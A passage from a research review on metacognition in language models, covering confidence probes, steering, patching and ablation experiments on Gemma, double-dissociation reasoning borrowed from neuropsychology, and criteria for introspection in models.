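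In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran one Llama model on 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision. The ratio for arts and literature rose from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, but the subjects' ranking by AUROC did not change. The paper concluded that lower precision reorganises the model's self-monitoring, but without a valid ratio there is no good evidence for this. Low d' values (0.37 to 0.89) probably pushed the ratios far from 1, because dividing by a small, uncertain number gives erratic results. The AUROCs do not depend on the ratio, so they remain usable.

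The ratio suits tasks in which a model chooses between two answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model on three such tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. Each task had at least 10,000 trials. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, mostly in line with how well the model performed the task. Some of the differences between subject areas in studies that use AUROC may therefore also reflect difficulty.

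### Comparing the two judgements fairly

It is unclear whether anyone has compared, on the same data, how well pre-answer and post-answer probes transfer between subject areas. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted whether models would answer correctly, while Armstrong and colleagues scored answers they had supplied, so their results cannot be compared with each other. Kale's recordings cover three subject areas, both before and after the answer, and could supply much of the data for such a comparison.

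For a fair comparison, a researcher would train both probes on one subject in the same model, then test both on the model's answers in another. The result should be relative to what a probe trained on the new subject can achieve:

share retained = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of probe trained on new subject − 0.5)

Suppose the transferred probes reach an AUROC of 0.60 before the answer and 0.68 after it, while probes trained on the new subject reach 0.70 and 0.80. The transferred probes then keep 50% and 60% of the new-subject probes' performance above chance (0.5), which would match the human pattern if the difference were larger than the margin of error. Comparing against probes trained on the new subject is important because some subjects are easier to judge than others. For instance, the trivia probe had a higher AUROC on cities than on trivia. A text-only classifier should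 be tested in the same way.

A comparison like those made in humans would need many models, each judging its confidence both before and after answering, in at least two subject areas. The researcher would then test whether scores for the judgements made after answering correlate more strongly between subject areas than scores for those made before. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) collected both kinds of judgement from 20 models and reported that the two kinds gave inconsistent results in 12 of them. That figure is unreliable because Cacioli (2026) later corrected the scoring in *Screen Before You Interpret*.

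The main difficulty is finding enough independent models. With the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas, a correlation must be at least 0.34 to be statistically significant, and detecting a difference between two correlations takes many more models. Models from the same developer may also resemble one another. Eight of the 33 came from Anthropic, and they had similar strengths and weaknesses across subjects.

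## Intervening on confidence inside models

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find. To find out, researchers have to change the model's hidden states, the closest equivalent to a brain injury, and see which judgement gets worse. Three 2026 papers from a group at Google DeepMind report detailed experiments of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model whose hidden states anyone can inspect.

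### When a model works out its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities.

Gemma first answered several thousand trivia questions and got 77% right. A new prompt then presented each question with Gemma's answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Gemma had to choose a rating without explaining it. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

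The line break comes after the answer but before the request for a rating. If the model computes its confidence only on request, changing the hidden state at the line break should have little effect on the rating.

To find a confidence direction for steering Gemma, the researchers averaged the hidden states from 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 it had rated "No chance", and subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects the model's stated confidence rather than its accuracy. The researchers then scaled the direction to 6% or 15% of the usual length of one token's hidden state in one layer, and added it to that state or subtracted it.

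Steering at the line break raised or lowered the later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the information reaches the line break first and then moves to the colon.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which reduced high ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the line break's original hidden state in layer 25 brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's brought back none. Restoring the final colon's in late layers brought back nearly all of it, as expected, because the model produces its rating from that hidden state.

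To test whether the line break carried confidence in the answer or just the answer itself, the researchers moved its hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the line break carries at least some information about confidence that applies to any answer.

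The researchers also blocked attention, which stops one token from getting information from another, in a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, then to the colon.

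In the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that information about confidence also passes through those tokens.

They repeated several of these tests at the last token before the answer, from which the model produces its first word. If stated confidence came from the same signal as the answer, changing this token should have changed the rating.

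| Test | Line break after the answer | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Rating rises or falls | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery | No recovery |
| Ablation | Some ratings change | No more change than at a control token |
| Share of variation in ratings that a probe predicts (R²) | About 0.75 | About 0.2 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the language model evaluates its answer using a different computation from the one that produces it, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. The weak relationship between token probabilities and ratings also supports this conclusion. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together predicted only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the hidden state at the line break predicted a further 38%.

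However, an ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. The rating prompt contains the whole question and answer, so later tokens can make up for damage to an earlier one. In Magistral, a model that reasons before it answers, ablating the hidden state at its line break did not change its ratings, although patching and swapping the same state did. Information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, so the model could probably get it from elsewhere. The last token before Gemma's answer could similarly matter without an ablation showing it.

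Large changes to hidden states can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report that their changes stayed within the model's natural variation. Their figures support this for patching, ablation and the weaker steering, but not for the stronger steering. The stronger steering left the line break's hidden state with a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the original, whereas states from different questions usually have a similarity of at least 0.998 to each other. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the results, because equally large changes at the next token did not affect the ratings.

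These experiments show what raises or lowers a confidence rating, but not what makes it informative. The patient studies that support a dissociation mostly measured how well judgements separated right answers from wrong ones. A comparable intervention in a model would have to lower AUROC, which measures that separation. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure AUROC after their interventions.

### Steering the choice to abstain

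Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, instead intervened before the model answered. They gave Gemma factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised the model to choose "5" unless it saw a clearly correct one. Every question actually had a correct answer.

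The researchers steered Gemma at the last token before the answer. They built the steering direction from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of these, Gemma clearly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 the preference was slight. They then tested the direction on 500 other questions.

| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
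| None | 28.2% | – |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Steering changed how often Gemma answered far more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Gemma answered 33.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards caution and 93% when steered most strongly the other way. Assuming steering didn't change the answers themselves, about 51% of the additional answers were right, not much less than the 59% for questions Gemma answered even when steered towards caution. Much of the effect may therefore have been on willingness to answer.

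Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence between abstaining and the best answer, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But the confidence measure in this analysis is nearly the same as the decision. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains whenever "5", the abstention option, is more probable than its best answer. Steering could not have changed the choice without changing those probabilities. The steering direction also came from the difference between those probabilities, so it may partly be a direction for writing "5". The effect peaked in layer 31, halfway through the model, which suggests that steering did more than directly change the output. A better test would give the abstention option a different number in each question.

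In a part of the study that did not depend on steering, the researchers first asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma, the same questions without the option to abstain. They recorded two measures of confidence, the probability of the chosen option and a rating the model gave afterwards in a separate prompt that showed it its answer. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when the model would later abstain, even after controlling for the other.

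Random variation in the ratings probably does not explain the low correlation. In the trivia experiment, Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two different prompts correlated at 0.63. If the ratings here are equally reliable and the option probabilities contain no noise, an observed correlation of 0.35 implies a true correlation of about 0.35 / √0.63, or 0.44. The option probabilities would have to be very noisy for both measures to reflect the same underlying quantity.

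A probe of Gemma's hidden state just before it answered could nevertheless partly predict both kinds of confidence: 58% of the variation in the option probabilities and 39% in the later ratings. Most of the variation it predicted in each measure could not be predicted from the other measure. Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost none of the variation in either.

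The 39% is about twice the figure the researchers found just before the answer to an open trivia question. A likely reason is that the model can already compare the listed options and favour one. Its later rating would then partly concern a choice it had almost made, which makes it harder to tell whether abstaining is a judgement about the future.

### Detecting errors

Kumaran and colleagues measured something closer to metacognitive sensitivity in their study of error detection. They showed Gemma its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. d' measures how well these verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning not at all.

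On 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring the hidden state at the line break after the answer in layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the one at the answer's last token in layer 15 recovered all of it.

Ablating the line break alone, by contrast, had almost no effect in any layer. Ablating the answer's last token in layer 22 eliminated error detection, but that token also carries the answer, so the model may have lost what it was supposed to judge. In layer 27, d' was 0.82 after ablating that token alone and only 0.31 after ablating it together with the line break. The line break therefore carries useful information, but the model can usually get the same information elsewhere.

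This seems to conflict with the first study, in which ablating the line break changed some of Gemma's ratings. The ablation may have shifted ratings without making them less informative. The first study counted every changed rating, including a change from "Likely" to "Very good chance", while d' falls only if the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones less well. The two studies also used different prompts, so the model may have relied on the line break more in one than in the other.

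The study also roughly compares knowing a subject with evaluating an answer. The researchers had Gemma answer each question 20 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They trained one probe at the line break to predict this share and another to predict whether Gemma would accept its answer. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.007, which Kumaran and colleagues take to mean that error detection is independent of how reliably the model can retrieve the fact.

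A low cosine similarity is weak support for that conclusion. In the same paper, acceptance probes trained on two different tasks had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, yet the one trained on comparing sentences worked nearly as well on trivia as the one trained on trivia. A better test would measure how well each probe predicts what the other was trained to predict. Both probes also read a hidden state from after the answer, so even a clear separation at that point would not show that predictions made before the answer use a separate signal.

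One result resembles Hart's test, which also concerned predicting later success on a question just failed. After judging its answer, Gemma got a second attempt. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. A researcher trained a probe at the line break after the first answer to predict which second attempts would succeed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.61. But Gemma's stated confidence did no better than chance, at 0.52, so the model itself showed no ability to tell which errors it could correct.

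### Changing judgements made before the answer

Fu and colleagues asked models to say yes or no to whether they could answer a question correctly, a judgement that clearly comes before the answer. Patching the hidden states of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes restored this judgement most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research using the same method on factual recall had found the strongest effect about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves what it knows and then judges it.

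The difference in depth may have a simpler cause, the position of the tokens. Restoring the question's own tokens mattered mainly in early and middle layers. The late effect came from tokens after the question, where the model was about to write "yes" or "no". Hidden states close to an output usually matter most in later layers, whatever the output is, as they did at Gemma's final colon.

Judgements before and after the answer also show no clear sign of depending on different depths. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the recovery of the pre-answer judgement peaked in layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six wordings. Kumaran and colleagues studied error detection in the same model by probing the line break after the answer in layer 20. The comparison is loose because the first figure comes from an intervention and the second from a probe.

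Fu and colleagues also changed what models knew by training them on new facts. This raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered the AUROC of self-judgement in six, but in five of those six the fall was only 0.016 to 0.042. A separate evaluation of the six Qwen models found a change in the same direction for each one, so the small falls are probably not all noise.

Training a model only to judge whether it could answer had a more selective effect. AUROC rose in all seven models, while accuracy dropped by 14 percentage points in the smallest and stayed the same or rose by up to three points in the others. A model's self-judgement can therefore improve with little change in its answers.

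Ordinary training alters many weights and might damage the self-judgement by accident, so Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, which writes chosen facts directly into a model's weights. After they edited 200 facts, accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC of the self-judgement fell from 0.59 to 0.55. This change is in the same direction as the one after ordinary training, but with only 200 questions, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

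Their most selective intervention changed the prompt rather than the model. Using a Qwen model they had trained to judge its knowledge, they placed short texts before 1,460 questions and excluded any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average probability of "yes, I can answer" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
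| A related but false sentence | 0.77 | 40% |

Unrelated words made the model much less confident but did not reduce its accuracy. False sentences made it more confident and slightly less accurate. Reder's participants similarly thought they knew more answers after seeing words from the questions. The model's increased confidence fits the theory that a feeling of knowing depends on how familiar a question seems, although a false sentence could also suggest an answer.

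These experiments show that a model's knowledge and its prediction of success can change separately. Because none of them measured confidence after the answer, they don't show whether predicting success and evaluating an answer can also dissociate.

### Two halves of a double dissociation

Together, the results of Kumaran and colleagues' first two papers look like a double dissociation. Changing the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence in one paper but a large effect on abstention in the other. Changing the line break after the answer affected stated confidence but could not have affected a decision the model had already made.

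That last part is true of any model, because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. The evidence for a dissociation therefore depends on the different effects of steering before the answer, and those effects were measured in experiments that differ in several ways.

| | Stated confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open trivia questions | Four options and a fifth for abstaining |
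| What the model has seen before the steered token | The question | The question and every option |
| Source of the steering direction | High against low ratings of given answers | Large against small preference for answering |
| Outcome | Rating of an answer already in the prompt | Whether the model chooses "5" |

The choice of steering direction might fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The abstention study used a direction that separated strong from weak preferences for answering, then measured how often the model answered. The other study looked for a direction related to later ratings in a hidden state that contains little information about them. Steering along a weak direction could fail there even if the hidden state affected confidence in some other way. The second study's patching and ablation results do not depend on a steering direction, but the abstention study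 has no matching tests.

The multiple-choice format could also explain the result. The model can compare the four options before it writes anything, but it may not have settled on an answer to an open question by the last token of the prompt. To separate the effect of the format from that of the type of judgement, researchers could ask for stated confidence on the multiple-choice questions and steer the same token.

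Abstaining is also doubtful as a prospective judgement, because the model can choose an answer internally before deciding whether to write it. In another part of the study, the prompt explicitly told models to pick an answer, estimate its chance of being correct without writing the estimate down, and abstain if the chance was below a given threshold. That is retrospective confidence in an unstated answer. Siedlecka and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when they had seen a possible solution to an anagram but had not yet responded to it.

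The prompt in the steering experiment did not tell Gemma to choose an answer first, but it did say that there might be no correct option, so the model could treat abstaining as the answer "none of these". Whether the model abstains also depends on how bad it is to be wrong, so a cautious model and a model with low confidence in its knowledge can abstain equally often. Asking the model for its probability of success before showing it the options would give a much clearer prospective judgement.

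The two papers show that a model's confidence after answering depends partly on information it gathers from the finished answer, and that steering the model before it answers can change whether it answers at all. A single system that updates its estimate as it reads could produce both results, so they do not form a double dissociation.

### The missing crossed experiment

A proper test would cross two kinds of damage with two kinds of judgement in the same model and on the same questions. No published study appears to have done this. It could have these steps:

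1. Choose a model and several thousand open questions, and record the model's normal answers.
2. In one set of runs, show only the question and ask for the probability that the model will answer correctly. In another set, show the question and the recorded answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. Keep the scale and wording as similar as possible.
3. Using other questions, find the attention heads and other components that contribute most to each rating.
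4. Ablate each set of components at every token in both kinds of run, so that the damage can affect both judgements. Do the same with randomly chosen components in similar layers.
5. Have the damaged model answer the questions again, and use only ablations that leave almost all of its answers unchanged.
6. Calculate the AUROC of both ratings on all of the questions.

The experiment also needs a control rating unrelated to knowledge, like the pleasantness ratings in Chua and colleagues' brain-imaging study. For example, the model could rate how formal each question sounds. If an ablation makes that rating less accurate too, it has probably damaged the model's general ability to give ratings.

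Here is an invented result that would count as a double dissociation.

| Components ablated | AUROC before the answer | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Set A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Set B | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.75 |

To test the interaction, subtract the post-answer AUROC from the pre-answer AUROC for each set, then compare the two differences:

(0.60 − 0.75) − (0.69 − 0.66) = −0.18

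With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.012. If the errors were independent, the standard error of this result would be about 0.024, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it. A real experiment would estimate the standard error by resampling the questions, because all four AUROCs come from the same set.

Ablation can also push nearly every rating to one end of the scale, which would hide differences that the model still represents. A model that answers "Almost certain" to everything has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it gives that rating a probability of 99% when its answer is right and 60% when it is wrong. Researchers should therefore average all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the rating the model writes.

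In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find candidate components. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced which components carried the resulting change in confidence. They kept the cases in which confidence fell. Most of the ten highest-ranking components were the same across three sets of questions. Ablating the ten in a Llama model reduced its calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02 on one set.

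That improvement doesn't show that the model's confidence became more informative, because a model that states the same confidence for every answer can be perfectly calibrated. Zhao and colleagues asked for confidence only after the model had answered, and changed the components only at the last token. A crossed experiment could also ablate the same components throughout the text and ask the model to predict, before it answers, whether it will be correct.

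Keeping the answers the same may be the hardest requirement. In small agents built for such tests, ablation can make confidence collapse without reducing task accuracy, but an ordinary language model may not have a separate part for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Teplica and colleagues in which the components that helped a model answer correctly also contributed to a probe's estimate of whether the model knew the answer. If predictions depend on the same components that retrieve facts, damaging those components will change the answers too. Researchers would then need to use a gentler intervention, such as removing one direction from the hidden states or placing Fu and colleagues' misleading sentences before the question, and measure its effect on both judgements.

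## What a matching or missing dissociation would show

The crossed experiment would show which judgements each ablation impairs. Inferring that the model has separate monitors, or any monitor at all, requires a further argument, and neuropsychologists have disputed arguments of this kind for decades.

### From two patients to two systems

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined double dissociation in 1955 and thought it could supply "conclusive proof" that two functions are separate. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, defends the more modest view that a double dissociation supports separate systems if having two systems explains the pattern better than the alternatives do, which is how evidence supports theories in the rest of science.

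Davies gives an example from memory research. In the 1960s, most researchers believed that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. But KF, who had a head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits, yet learned new pairs of words normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice recalls calling this "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of it. Researchers then moved towards the view that there was a second route into long-term memory.

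KF's case was persuasive because the leading theory ruled it out. Accounts of confidence are harder to rule out, because a single monitor that receives different information before and after the answer can produce a double dissociation too. Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how much a result should count:

odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of the result on theory 1 / chance of it on theory 2)

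Suppose the crossed experiment would produce a double dissociation 60% of the time if a model had two monitors, and 40% of the time if it had one monitor with two sources of information. Finding a double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favor of two monitors by 1.5. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give two monitors a probability of 60%.

Shallice also described how damage to one system can look like damage to two, which he called a resource artefact. It can happen when two tasks depend on the same system but tolerate damage differently. Here is an invented example for a model with one confidence mechanism.

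| Damage to the mechanism | AUROC before the answer | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mild | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Severe | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Mild damage lowers the pre-answer judgement's score by 0.15 and the post-answer judgement's by only 0.02. Severe damage lowers them by 0.17 and 0.28. The interaction is (0.55 − 0.78) − (0.53 − 0.52) = −0.24, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.18 in the invented result for the crossed experiment. An interaction this large requires only that the post-answer judgement hold up under mild damage and deteriorate sharply under severe damage.

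Shallice's remedy is to compare the two damaged systems with each other on each task and require each to do better than the other on one of them. A significant interaction without this crossover is not enough. The severely damaged model above is worse on both tasks, so it doesn't meet the requirement. The invented result for the crossed experiment does. Before the answer, the model did worse with set A ablated than with set B ablated (0.60 against 0.69), and after the answer it did better (0.75 against 0.66).

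The crossover rules out a single quantity that drives both scores, provided neither score ever falls as the quantity rises. Set A leaves the higher post-answer score, so it would have to leave more of the quantity than set B. But set B leaves the higher pre-answer score, so it would have to leave more than set A, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives this proof.

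The assumption that neither score falls is essential. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce results that look like single or double dissociations. This could happen with confidence judgments, since Fu and colleagues' models usually judged themselves less accurately after learning new facts. A change in knowledge alone might therefore raise one AUROC and lower the other.

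Dunn and Kirsner therefore ask for a reversed association, in which two scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues instead that a double dissociation is enough if researchers already know which direction counts as better on each measure.

In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij compared seven ways in which one or two processes might support two tasks. If each score only rises, or only falls, as a process becomes more efficient, even a reversed association rules out only one of these, a single process supporting both tasks. The tasks may still share one or both of two processes, and one process may depend on the other. A monitor that uses familiarity and answer fit would count as two processes here, because it has two inputs.

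### Damaged networks

Researchers can test the inference directly in artificial networks, because they know how a network is built before they damage it. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a small network that pronounced words by way of their meaning. The network had no separable components, but some damage mainly impaired its reading of concrete words and other damage mainly impaired its reading of abstract ones.

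Bullinaria explains how this happened in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network represented concrete words by many features of meaning and abstract words by few. Concrete words relied more on a group of "clean-up" units attached to the meanings, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections from the letters. Cutting connections at either site therefore did more harm to the kind of word that relied more on that site. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two sites modules.

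Damage to a single site can also produce both patterns. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) trained ten simpler networks, with one set of units for letters and another for meanings, and made ten copies of each. They removed connections between the two sets at random. Most copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Removing connections among the meaning units almost always reduced performance more on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues counted differences of any size as dissociations, and performance fell on both kinds of word, so many of these dissociations may be slight.

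Davies reports clearer figures from Plunkett and Bandelow, who damaged a network at random 13,720 times. The network produced the past tenses of verbs, and it handled regular and irregular verbs by the same route. In 126 cases it kept at least 95% of its performance on regular verbs and lost at least half on irregular ones. In one case the reverse happened. The chance that two damaged copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore

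2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) = about 1.3 in a million

But anyone who searched all 13,720 would find such a pair. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2022) similarly describes apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the two tails of a bell curve.

Researchers who ablate language models have the same freedom to search. Suppose they try 1,000 sets of components, none of which really affects one judgement more than the other. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, measurement error alone gives the difference between the two AUROCs a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the errors are independent, the largest and smallest of the 1,000 differences will typically be about 0.11 apart, which looks like a highly significant interaction. Testing the chosen sets on new questions solves this problem. But a real quirk of one network, like the single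 odd case in Plunkett and Bandelow's study, would reappear on new questions, so researchers also need to repeat the experiment in separately trained models.

Davies lists three assumptions behind using patients with brain damage to study the healthy mind: the mind has partly independent components, damage removes components without adding new ones, and healthy people share the same components. The second assumption is safer for a language model than for a patient because the weights stay fixed after an ablation, although intact parts can still compensate. The third is less safe because models differ in their design and training data.

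A replicated crossover in language models would therefore be good evidence that the two judgements depend on at least two quantities. It would be much weaker evidence of how the models are organised. Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to argue each case on its merits.

### Four possible results

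A double dissociation between pre-answer and post-answer confidence would suggest that a model has separate monitors, but not that it monitors its own knowledge. An engineer could attach two text classifiers to a language model, one that predicts from a question's wording whether models tend to get it wrong, and one that predicts from an answer's wording whether it is wrong. Switching off the first would impair only pre-answer confidence, and switching off the second would impair only post-answer confidence, even though neither classifier uses the model's hidden states. Another model might keep one accurate record of how well it remembers each fact and use it for both judgements. Damage to that record would impair both judgements, so they would not dissociate even though the model monitors its own knowledge.

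Suppose an ablation makes both judgements less accurate without changing the answers or the control rating. The explanation most favourable to monitoring is that the model used a single estimate of its own knowledge before and after answering, and has now lost it. The ablation could also have removed a representation of how hard questions are. Moran and Whiting's results make this a serious possibility, since a model's confidence predicted another model's success about as well as it predicted the model's own. But if post-answer confidence no longer separates right from wrong answers to the same question, the model has lost more than a representation of difficulty.

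A joint impairment could also occur because the ablation happened to damage two monitors at once, just as one injury can damage neighbouring parts of the brain. Researchers could test this by ablating various components to different degrees and plotting one AUROC against the other. If a single quantity drives both, the points should lie along one rising curve, apart from measurement error. Henson notes that the lack of such a consistent relationship between two measures across conditions is evidence for more than one module.

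If **only the pre-answer judgement** gets worse, the model may have lost something it needs for predicting success but not for checking an answer. That would be an interesting form of self-monitoring, because it would involve estimating the model's limits before testing them. But the pre-answer judgement may just be more fragile, or the finished answer may make up for what the model lost. If **only the post-answer judgement** gets worse, the result would support self-monitoring if the model had lost a check on its own answers, but not if it had lost a detector for some feature of the text that any reader could use, such as length or hesitant wording.

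**If each judgement failed alone** under a different ablation, that would answer the objection about fragility but not the one about text classifiers. The result would be much stronger evidence of self-monitoring if the ablations removed information specific to the model. For example, a model's pre-answer confidence might predict its own success with an AUROC of 0.70 and an equally accurate model's success with an AUROC of 0.64. If an ablation lowered the first figure to 0.64 and left the second unchanged, it would have removed the model's information about itself but not its information about questions in general. Researchers could make the same comparison for post-answer confidence by showing both models the same answers.

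The remaining possibility is that **neither judgement** gets worse under any ablation. Supporters of monitoring could say that the model has backup mechanisms, as Gemma seems to have for detecting errors, while sceptics could say that it never had a monitor to damage. The sceptics' explanation would be most convincing if the undamaged model's AUROC were already near 0.5, as Claude's was for pre-answer confidence in mathematics.

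The test could also miss separate monitors. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules. So failing to find a dissociation in a language model is weak evidence that the model has only one monitor. The evidence is stronger if the same method can find two monitors in a network deliberately built with two.

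### Privileged access and second-order computation

Liu and colleagues note that studies disagree on how far language models show metacognition, and that researchers disagree on what the word means for a model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the model's report depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

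Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had trained a probe on a model's hidden states and used its scores to sort sentences into two groups. The model saw some of the sentences with their groups and then successfully predicted the groups of new ones. The sentences described acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, and the probe had learned that distinction. The model could therefore have used the sentences' meaning to predict the groups, although its success had looked like evidence that it could monitor its own hidden states. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, which were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always naming the more common group.

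Ji-An and colleagues had also sorted sentences by the main axis of variation among the hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these groups from token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the model.

They found much the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between what a model remembers and what its prompt says. For example, a model might remember that Paris is the capital of France while the prompt says it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each belief registered inside the model, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Two models were right 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", or of "Paris" and "Rome",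 was right 48% to 57% of the time. The comparison favored the classifier, which had far more examples to learn from, but it shows that much of the information was available without observing the conflict.

But token embeddings are part of the model and reflect its training, so a classifier that uses them may learn how often a name appeared in the model's training data, which is already a little information about what the model knows. A classifier built on another program's summary of the text, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, would be a stricter control. The test with shuffled labels is also limited, since people can't report arbitrary patterns among their neurons either. Singh and colleagues argue only that the published experiments don't demonstrate privileged access, and they acknowledge that some version of these experiments still might.

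In an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, the model has privileged access by design. Lindsey added vectors for various concepts to the hidden states of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept, but added no vector. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could do the original task, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the options included interference through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no interference. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

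Telling the two kinds of interference apart would still not satisfy the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state are unusually large. The rule could be very reliable, but nothing in it would represent a hidden state as a hidden state. They suggest looking for three further properties:

- The signal generalises to all the cases that its supposed content covers.
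- Other processes use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to express doubt.
- Researchers can separate what it supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it.

Privileged access can also arise without monitoring. A model might predict its own behaviour by working out its answer internally and basing the prediction on it. Pre-answer confidence could work this way whenever the model's hidden states from processing the question already favour an answer.

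A model might also have learned facts about itself. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices according to random preferences, such as how much different features of a refrigerator matter. The models' reports of these preferences correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the preferences behind their choices. The models may have been recalling a stored description instead of observing a decision. Similarly, a model that expects to fail at arithmetic may simply have learned that it is bad at arithmetic.

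### Two meanings of "second-order"

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order architecture, while Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for second-order computation is insufficient. They disagree partly because they define "second-order" differently. Kumaran and colleagues follow Fleming and Daw in calling a system second-order if it evaluates an answer using a variable partly separate from the one that produced it. Singh and colleagues call a state second-order if it is about another state. If a model answers "Jupiter", its hidden state at the following line break could contain a separate evaluation that Jupiter fits the question. That evaluation would meet the first definition but not the second, because it would be about planets, not about the model.

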